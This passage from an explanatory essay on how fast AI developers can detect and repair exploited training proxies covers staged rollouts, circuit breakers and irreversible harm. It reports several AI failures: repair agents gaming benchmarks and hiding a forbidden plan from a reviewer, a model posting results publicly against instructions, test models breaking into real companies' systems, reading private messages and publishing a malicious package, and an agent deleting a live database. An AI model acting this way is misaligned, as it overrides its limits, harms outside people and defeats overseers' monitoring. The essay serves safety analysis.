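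This stopping rule shows that the environments could withstand one particular attacker. Training involves many more attempts, about 25,000 per step (16 at each of 1,568 tasks). An exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would escape 1,000 random probes about 90% of the time, but would appear two or three times in a typical training step. A deliberate attacker should do better than random probing, but the model also improves during training, and Rajan's newer attacker found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as the older one. It would therefore make sense to repeat the search during the run, with the latest checkpoint as the attacker.

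Besides using the hack agent, Xiaomi kept auditing attempts during training. For many coding tasks, an AI grader compared the attempts and set the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero before the model learned from it. This cuts the lag to almost nothing for exploits the grader recognizes. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout both runs. That is a good result, but the figure excludes any cheats the grader missed and doesn't separate the grader's contribution from the hack agent's. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget, or about $330,000, and part of that paid for ranking honest solutions.

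### Automating the repair

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the repair work. The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and a small open model that showed each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score on three to five public benchmarks. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

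The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each person. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

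In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The repair closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. The same kind of audit was used to guide the search and measure the result, so the 65% figure may overstate how well the repair worked.

These agents are optimizers too, and their proxy is the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents copied the benchmarks' format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The check on general abilities was also loose and could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in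 all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The experiment covers the repair delay for failures that people have already noticed and can measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports similar success with an earlier agent on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. An unfamiliar exploit has no benchmark, so somebody still has to notice it, understand it and build a test. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 answers by hand for every benchmark they considered. They also warn that failures which appear only after days of work will take longer to study, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) raises the more serious problem that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments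 even without trying to deceive anyone.

Software patching gives a measure of how often quick repairs are wrong. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to fix. The usual check is whether the original attack still crashes the program, and the best three agents passed it more than 97% of the time. Against other attacks on the same flaw, their pass rate fell to 75–82%. When the program also had to keep working properly, it fell to about half. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and larger budgets did not help.

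A typical bad patch suppresses the symptom. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when reading them. The agent added a check where the program crashed. Similar functions still crashed, and some inputs now produced wrong results without any error. By design, PatchBench contains flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents probably do better on ordinary ones. Exploits in proxies often have the same structure, though, because the bad answer appears far from the rule that rewarded it.

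The lag continues after a failed repair. Suppose an agent writes a repair in half a day, half of its repairs work, and the team needs five days to notice a failure. On average, one repair fails before one succeeds, so the expected time is six days. If the team instead spends a day testing each repair and catches every bad one before release, the expected time falls to three days. Flaws like the 67 that no agent could fix would still need a person, however often the agents tried.

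### Using scores that arrive late

Some graders are accurate but slow. A human reviewer or a panel of large models may return a score many steps after the model has learned from a quicker, rougher one. Developers can ignore the late score or hold up training until it arrives. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, proposes to put late scores in a queue and add a correction to the next update:

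w · α · ρ · (slow score − quick score).

Here w can give older scores less weight, and α sets the overall strength of the correction. The ratio ρ is the current model's probability of making the same attempt divided by the old model's, and Raj caps it at 1. If the quick grader gave an exploit 1 and the slow grader gives it 0, the correction at full weight is −1, which cancels the earlier reward. Raj proves that if every late score eventually counts in full and ρ averages 1, the corrections recover the whole difference between the two graders on average. If late scores count for only 90%, the corrections miss a tenth of the difference.

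Raj tested this on a toy problem with two slow graders and an average delay of 25 steps. Ignoring the late scores left an error of 0.045 in the learned behaviour. Waiting for them reduced the error to 0.0017 but took 26 times as long. The queue reduced it to 0.0009 without the extra time. The uncertainty ranges for waiting and queueing overlap widely, so the queue's only clear advantage over waiting is speed. Raj has not yet tested the method in a full training run of a language model.

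A fast-growing exploit would be a difficult case. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, an exploit goes from 1% to 11% of attempts in 25 steps. The current model is then about 11 times as likely to use it as the model from 25 steps earlier, so a full correction would need a ρ of about 11, but the cap keeps it at 1. The toy comparison avoided this problem by fixing ρ at 1. Late scores are still worth using because they move the model in the right direction, but they do not make the first correction arrive earlier.

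### Slowing the optimizer

A team that cannot shorten the lag can reduce the growth rate instead. One way is to have the model make fewer attempts at each problem. Going from 16 attempts to eight roughly halves the chance of finding a rare exploit in any one step, but it also makes hard problems less useful for training. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success falls from 56% to 34%, and without a success the model has no correct solution to learn from.

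Smaller updates slow the exploit more directly. Halving their size roughly halves the exploit's growth rate per step, but the model also needs about twice as many steps to learn its tasks. For Xiaomi's larger model, the extra steps could cost another $2.6 million. The exploit may be just as common by the time the model reaches the same skill, so the main benefit is more time for someone to notice it. Deng and colleagues' safer problem orders, which nearly doubled the time to onset, are a cheaper way to gain that time.

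Pausing training stops the exploit from growing while people check. Raj's 26-fold slowdown came from waiting after every step. If a team trains for 50 steps and then pauses for as long as 25 steps would take, the run takes 1.5 times as long. The exploit can still grow between pauses. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, it would go from 0.1% to 13% of attempts over those 50 steps. A pause also needs a purpose, such as the repairs during Anthropic's April freeze.

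The whole industry now faces the same choice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that risk prevention needs time to catch up with capabilities. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that with today's models an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

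Anthropic has since delayed the next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The longer wait looks more useful for catching hidden problems. Organizations in Mandiant's data took a median of 14 days to notice an intruder, so about half of the intrusions would have gone unnoticed for longer than Anthropic's wait.

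In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even the extra year or two he hopes for would probably use up that lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls held China back.

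Developers pay for most of these measures, but not for all of them.

| Measure | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for exploits first | Computing and a later start | The developer |
| Automating repairs | Repairs that only appear to work | Users, if the tests miss the failure |
| Queueing late scores | Little computing, but an unproven method | The developer |
| Fewer attempts or smaller updates | Slower learning | The developer |
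| Pausing a run | Idle machines and a later release | The developer and waiting customers |
| Delaying the next generation | Lost ground to rivals and later benefits | The company that waits, and people the new model would have helped |

A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, which is the main argument for making the rules apply to everyone. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

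### Choosing what to change

A team should start by measuring how long each stage of a correction takes, including time spent waiting. Some stages are easy to divide among several people. If one reviewer needs four days to read 400 flagged attempts, four reviewers can do it in one. Other stages have to happen in order, such as understanding an exploit before designing the repair. The best stage to shorten is the longest one that the team cannot run in parallel.

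In the ten-day example, automation leaves 0.8 days of computer work and two days of human judgement. Doubling the computers' speed again would save 0.4 days, while halving the time for judgement would save a day. If most of the two days is waiting, the team can keep a reviewer on call and agree in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence. If reviewers need the full two days to understand the exploit, the team has to slow the optimizer. With a lag of 2.8 days, Åström and Murray's margin of 0.3 allows a growth rate of about 0.11 per day. The accelerated exploit grows at 0.5 per day, so the optimizer would have to run at just over a fifth of its current speed.

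## Limiting harm while a repair is pending

Slowing an optimizer gives people more time to repair a proxy, but a system that is already in use keeps doing harm until they finish. How much harm it does depends on how many people use it, what it can do and how soon it is stopped. A company can control all of these before it knows what will go wrong.

### Releasing to a few users first

The harm from a faulty version in a staged rollout depends on the size of the stage. On average,

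expected harm = share released × sessions per day × harm rate × lag.

Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions a day, a new version does harm in one session in 10,000, and the company takes five days to withdraw it. A full release would cause 500 harmful sessions, and a release to 1% would cause five. These figures assume a constant harm rate. If users copied a harmful trick from one another and the rate doubled every day, the total over five days would be about nine times as high.

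A smaller stage also takes longer to reveal the harm. By the earlier rule of dividing three by the rate, a team needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A full release reaches that number in 43 minutes, but a 1% stage takes three days, which leaves two of the five days for withdrawing the version. If people recognize only half of the harmful sessions they see, the three-day wait doubles to six.

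Suppose that people recognize one harmful session in ten, and that the company needs two days after the first recognition to withdraw the version. About ten harmful sessions will occur before the first recognition, however small the stage, because a smaller stage slows the harm and its discovery equally. A smaller stage reduces the harm done during the two days before withdrawal.

| Share released | Average time until someone recognizes the harm | Harmful sessions by then | Harmful sessions in the next two days |
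|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 1 day | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 days | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 days | 10 | 0.2 |

Reducing a full release to 10% prevents 180 harmful sessions, while reducing a 1% release to 0.1% prevents about two and makes the company wait three months longer to learn of the problem.

A single harmful session may not show that the new version is worse, because the old one may do the same kind of harm. If one in 10,000 of the old version's sessions is harmful and the new version doubles that rate, a team needs about 165,000 sessions to tell the two versions apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A rollout stage that sends 1% of traffic to the new version takes more than two weeks to produce that many.

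### What a small stage can miss

Software engineers call the first small stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That increase can look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service, so engineers have to measure the canary separately and compare it with the old version over the same period. Comparing this week with last week is risky because traffic changes for many other reasons.

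Google recommends starting a canary with a small stage that checks for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then using a larger stage for subtler metrics. It suggests tracking no more than about a dozen metrics. If their limits are too strict, the canary raises false alarms, and engineers may start to ignore it or switch it off.

The method prevents some incidents but far from all. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which announces a tool for the purpose, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Some kinds of harm are especially likely to get through:

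- **Rare harm.** Three days at 1% gives 30,000 sessions in the example. A harm that occurs once in a million sessions has only a 3% chance of appearing in them, but after full release it occurs about once a day.
- **Slow harm.** Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If an AI agent works on each task for a week, a three-day stage ends before the agent finishes anything. Some harm appears later still, as when a customer waits for a call that never comes.
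- **Harm that depends on scale.** Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load. Similarly, a navigation assistant that sends drivers down a quiet street may cause no trouble with 1% of drivers and a traffic jam with all of them.

A small share of users can also cause a large share of the harm. Google notes that its calculation covers failed requests but not incidents such as data leaks. One session with access to a whole database could leak all of it.

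A team can initially avoid exposing users to the new version by sending it copies of real requests and discarding its answers. This works well for a model that only writes text, but an agent that can send emails or make payments would carry out the copied requests too, unless the team gave it simulated tools.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The frequent updates to its detection rules skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new attacks.

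On 19 July 2024, one of these rule updates crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run critical services.

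CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, although the program supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first rules of this type, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value there. Four earlier rules had worked without trouble, which made the new ones look safer than they were.

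If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the same computers, about 85,000 would have crashed in those 78 minutes instead of 8.5 million. The number could have been much lower, since crashes are easy to notice and the company could have stopped the update sooner. CrowdStrike now runs canary tests, then releases updates in progressively wider stages and waits after each one. Withdrawing the update did not restart the computers that had already crashed, and the number online took about ten days to return to roughly 99% of its usual level.

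Repairing a proxy involves the same conflict between speed and caution, because staging a repair leaves most users exposed to the exploit for longer. Suppose an exploit harms 100 people a day and a repair is ready. Limiting the repair to 1% of users for three days would let the exploit harm about 300 more people. With a 5% chance that the repair is faulty, this delay is worthwhile only if a faulty repair would harm more than about 6,000 people on full release. Staging may therefore be worthwhile for a new reward that changes every answer, but not for a narrow rule that blocks one exploit.

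### Limiting what a failure can reach

A staged rollout limits how many people use a faulty version. Restricted permissions, spending caps and isolation limit the blast radius, which is the most damage a failure can do before someone or something stops it.

Permissions should cover only what the task requires. An agent that answers questions about bills needs to read invoices but not to delete them. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to tighten such limits. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so nobody has to predict every harmful connection. To do this, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features.

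A spending cap has to apply to total spending as well as to each agent. If a company runs 1,000 agents with a daily cap of $500 each, a shared fault can cost $500,000 a day, or $2.5 million over a five-day lag. A company-wide cap of $20,000 a day would limit the loss to $100,000 over the same period. The cap should also count orders that an agent has placed but sellers have not yet filled. Otherwise, an agent could commit far more than its limit before the first bill arrived.

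Isolation failed in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. Its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error at an outside testing company gave them internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection. It now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, check the configuration before every evaluation, and have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision. Testers should also make sure that each task is solvable, because when a task isn't, agents often look for other routes, sometimes outside the permitted area.

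A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 tests on average and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same test about once in 10,000. If one configuration error can disable both, the second barrier gives no protection against that error.

Some actions are easy to make reversible. An assistant can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or hold a payment for a few days before sending it. The waiting period has to be longer than the correction lag. With the 17-day lag estimated earlier for a hosted coding assistant, a bin that keeps files for seven days would have lost everything from the first ten days by the time the proxy was repaired.

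Publishing is much harder to reverse. During an internal test, OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model also posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same benchmark had already used the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure helped those people, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous secret either.

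These limits do little against harm that a system can cause using its normal permissions. For example, the customer-service assistant that falsely promised calls needed only permission to write replies, which it had to have to do its job.

### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts a system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Losses can grow quickly without one, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in August 2012.

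Over several days, Knight had installed new software on its order-sending servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders to the market long after it should have stopped. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million unwanted trades.

Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up. Their monitoring program did not display the limits on these positions, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

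Knight had a $2 million limit on one account that collected the unwanted positions, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a breaker linked to the limit could have tripped within about a second. The final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a person with a clear instruction to disconnect could have saved most of the money.

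Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. The SEC criticized the firm for having no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading, and had responded with changes aimed at that particular mistake.

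The SEC also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the server with those entering it. This comparison would have revealed a malfunction whatever the cause, because 212 requests had produced millions of orders. A breaker for an AI system needs a similarly direct measure of trouble. The proxy score is unsuitable because an exploit raises it. Better choices include failures found in audits, user complaints, and the number of actions or dollars per request.

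### Where to set the threshold

A breaker with a badly chosen threshold may not trip at all. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains why this "flash crash" did not halt the stock market. The first threshold was a 10% fall, and even that would not have triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. The index also did not reflect much larger falls in some individual securities, a few of which traded for one cent.

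A circuit breaker for one futures contract did trip after a rapid fall of 5%, pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter and cancel orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and prices stabilized after the pause. This is consistent with CME's explanation, but one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause.

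US regulators responded by adding circuit breakers for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2012, the exchanges also changed the market-wide thresholds, as they had several times before.

| Rules from | First halt after a fall of | Further halts | Result |
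|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | Never tripped |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | Both tripped on 27 October 1997 |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% and 30% | Did not trip in the 2010 flash crash |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% and 20% | First halt tripped four times in March 2020 |

The early rules used a fixed number of points, so they became stricter as the index rose. By October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%. Falls of that size had occurred on 11 days since 1945, and regulators concluded that the October fall had not justified a halt. If an AI company set its breaker to trip at 100 flagged sessions a day, it would have the same problem if its traffic then grew tenfold, so a share of sessions is a better threshold.

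Choosing a threshold means balancing false trips against late ones. Suppose a monitor flags an average of four sessions an hour when nothing is wrong and 12 when an exploit is active. At the end of each hour, the breaker halts the system if that hour's flag count has reached the threshold. The results below assume that flags arrive at random.

| Threshold (flags per hour) | False halts | Average time to halt an exploit |
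|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 a month | 1.1 hours |
| 10 | 6 a month | 1.3 hours |
| 12 | 2 every three months | 1.9 hours |
| 15 | 1 every six years | 4.4 hours |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 removes almost all the false halts and adds about 45 minutes to the response. Most companies would probably accept the delay, because staff who see a false halt every day will soon stop taking halts seriously. But if an exploit could do serious harm within 45 minutes, keeping the low threshold or improving the monitor would be better.

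### Do people rush ahead of a halt?

China's experience shows that a circuit breaker might make matters worse. The country introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after its main share index fell 45% the previous summer. A 5% move in the index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the first threshold for a halt at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with about a minute of trading in between. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator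 said the breaker's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. Another possible cause is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and so cause the halt. Jian and colleagues found partial evidence for this. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely and traders tried harder to trade immediately. The link with price jumps did not appear in a comparison period before the breaker existed. But the price did not become more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. The evidence is limited because the breaker lasted only four trading days.

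*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to predict a magnet effect and finds the same pattern in US data, where volatility and trading both increased as the market approached a halt. The data cover 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The US breaker was in force throughout that period, so the data alone cannot show how the same falls would have gone without it.

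Other studies of the four US halts in March 2020 reach the opposite conclusion. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges, the industry's own regulator and trading firms, notes that the market fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. These near misses are evidence against a strong magnet effect, but a weaker one could still exist.

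The design of the breaker may explain some of the disagreement. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart in a volatile market, while the first two US thresholds are six points apart. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that a tight threshold is likely to backfire where prices normally move a lot. Chen also saw no obvious signs that the US market was malfunctioning before the March 2020 halts, and suggested looking for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in its model, a breaker triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by the price level.

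A similar effect could occur around AI systems if someone can anticipate the halt and gain by acting first. For example, if several teams share a monthly computing budget, each may start its largest jobs early because it expects the others to use up the rest. A related problem in training is that a model can learn to avoid whatever sets off a monitor. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the design to avoid encouraging the model to evade the monitor.

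### Halting an AI system and restarting it

An AI model paused because of an exploit should restart only when there is evidence of a repair. Waiting does not change the model's weights or repair its proxy, so a model that restarts on the same task with the same permissions will probably use the same exploit again. A stock market can restart on a timer because a pause gives buyers time to return. The first two levels of US market-wide trading halt end after 15 minutes, whether or not the cause has gone away.

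OpenAI did this with the long-running model it described in July 2026. A limited group of employees was using the model when it began to take unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access and, after the replays described earlier, restored it to a limited group. It judged that the bad actions the new safeguards still missed were of low severity, and it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. Keeping access limited was a sensible precaution because the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. Stopping the model completely was much easier than withdrawing a public product because few people had depended on it.

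The new monitor pauses individual sessions and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but a user who wants a result may be too quick to dismiss a real one, as some of Anthropic's reviewers were with flawed training environments. A company could let users override minor alarms but require someone outside the project to approve a restart after serious ones. It should also count pauses across all sessions, because twenty similar alarms in one day suggest a common cause that restarting the sessions one at a time would not fix.

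After its models' break-ins, Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had previously checked most evaluations by reviewing a sample of records afterwards. It then built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents harm from the actions it recognizes, however long the underlying repair takes, but any actions it misses still get through.

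Anthropic restarted its own security evaluations with the classifier and stronger isolation in place. It resumed outside evaluations under the new rules for testers, which also require a monitor that can end a test immediately. Anthropic follows the same rules internally. Keeping the internet off by default is less selective than the classifier, but it works even when a monitor misses a harmful action, as long as the isolation holds. With the internet off, the company learns less about how its models behave on the live internet.

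A halt can also delay the repair. Under the policy in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a service with a target of 99.99% availability may fail for 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes a month. Once the service has used up this allowance, engineers may not change it until it has regained some of the allowance or a new month begins. The policy exempts urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the failures. A halt without these exceptions would lengthen the correction lag.

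A company should test its breakers before it needs them and measure how long they take. US exchanges run market-wide tests four times a year, and the Working Group wants more trading firms to be required to take part. In March 2020, the stock exchanges halted automatically, but CME had to stop its futures trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. AI companies may need much longer. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. A company should account for any harm during that time when it decides how large a stage can be.

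## Harm that lands before the repair and cannot be undone

A halt stops harm from growing and a repair stops it from recurring, but neither restores what people have already lost. In the feedback equations, a loop succeeds if the error returns to zero, but irreversible harm remains even after the error is gone. A loop that performs well on average can therefore still fail because of a single bad case.

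### The chance of at least one loss

Let h be the hazard, the chance that an exploit causes an irreversible loss on any one day it is in use. An exploit that stays in use for τ days gets through them without such a loss with probability (1 − h)<sup>τ</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−hτ</sup> when h is small. If there are n exploits and they cause losses independently, the chance of at least one irreversible loss is

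1 − e<sup>−nhτ</sup>.

Suppose a company deals with 20 exploits a year, each with a 0.1% daily hazard of causing an irreversible loss, and the correction lag is 30 days. Any one exploit has a 3% chance of causing such a loss. For all 20, nhτ is 0.6, so the chance of at least one irreversible loss is 45%. Halving the lag reduces that chance to 26%. Reducing it to 1% would require a lag of about 12 hours.

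The number of exploits, the hazard and the lag all count equally in the formula. A company that can't correct exploits 60 times as fast may still be able to make each one a sixtieth as dangerous, for example by removing a permission.

The risk also accumulates, so a 45% chance of loss each year becomes a 95% chance of at least one loss in five years. If the company halves nhτ every year, the yearly values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on add up to 1.2, and the chance that it ever suffers an irreversible loss is 70%, with most of that risk in the first two years.

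The hazard is the hardest of the three to estimate because losses are rare. Twenty exploits lasting 30 days each add up to 600 exploit-days. Even if no loss occurs in that time, the hazard could still be 0.5% a day, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of observations). At that hazard, the next 600 exploit-days would have a 95% chance of including at least one loss.

### When exploits are linked or the hazard grows

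Real exploits are unlikely to be fully independent, and the hazard may not stay constant. The table shows how much this matters for 20 exploits with an average lag of 30 or 15 days. The hazard averages 0.1% a day in every row except the last, where it starts at 0.1% a day.

| Assumption | 30-day lag | 15-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent exploits, constant hazard | 45% | 26% |
| Either every exploit causes a loss or none does | 3% | 1.5% |
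| The hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero for all of them | 35% | 23% |
| The more dangerous half take five times as long to repair | 60% | 37% |
| Each exploit's hazard doubles every ten days | 87% | 41% |

The 3% in the second row is the chance of 20 losses at once, and the average number of losses is the same as in the first row. A company that could survive one loss but not 20 would be safer with independent exploits if it could stop after the first loss.

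In the third row, nobody knows whether the exploits are dangerous. A year without a loss only lowers the chance that they are dangerous from 50% to 23%.

The fourth row shows a case where half the exploits have a hazard of 0.02% and last 10 days, while the other half have a hazard of 0.18% and last 50 days. This could happen if the most damaging exploits are also the hardest to see. Multiplying the average hazard by the average lag then understates the risk.

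The hazard may grow during the lag because the exploit spreads or because the system using it becomes more capable. Shortening the lag then helps more than usual, since it removes the last days, which are the most dangerous. If the hazard instead doubles with each generation of models, a company has to halve its lag every generation to keep the risk per generation from rising.

Whether a model's decisions are independent also matters within a single incident. During one of the security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems, an internal model stopped its attack after recognizing the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 actions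 90% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

### What people can restore

The formula needs a definition of irreversible loss. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it. Harms can usefully be sorted by what would repair them.

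| What is damaged | What can restore it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An earlier checkpoint | Later training, and control over any copies outside the company |
| Data | A backup that the system could not reach | Changes since the backup, and the time offline |
| Money | A refund, insurance or compensation | Anything beyond what others can pay |
| Secret information | New passwords, if the secret was a password | Privacy, and control over who uses the information |
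| Lives and health | Treatment, for some injuries | Lives, and health that treatment cannot restore |
| The ability to correct the system | Whatever controls people still have | Possibly every later repair |

Preparation can make an otherwise permanent harm reversible. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. Some rental companies could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The hosting provider, Railway, later restored the data from separate disaster backups. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway now keeps all deleted data for 48 hours, including data that an agent deletes. This lowers h even if correcting the agent takes just as long, provided someone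 notices the deletion within those 48 hours.

Once information is public, a single copy is enough to keep it public. For example, OpenAI's long-running model posted a method publicly, and Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, found the post during a test by another company. Claude built on the method and credited the source in its own record-setting entry.

The Anthropic break-ins had more serious effects. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise and downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories, altered records and deleted an account. The company may be able to rebuild the account and correct the records, but it cannot undo Claude's reading of the private messages.

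In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The public repository removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Ordinary users might have been much less prepared, but one of these companies' systems still leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

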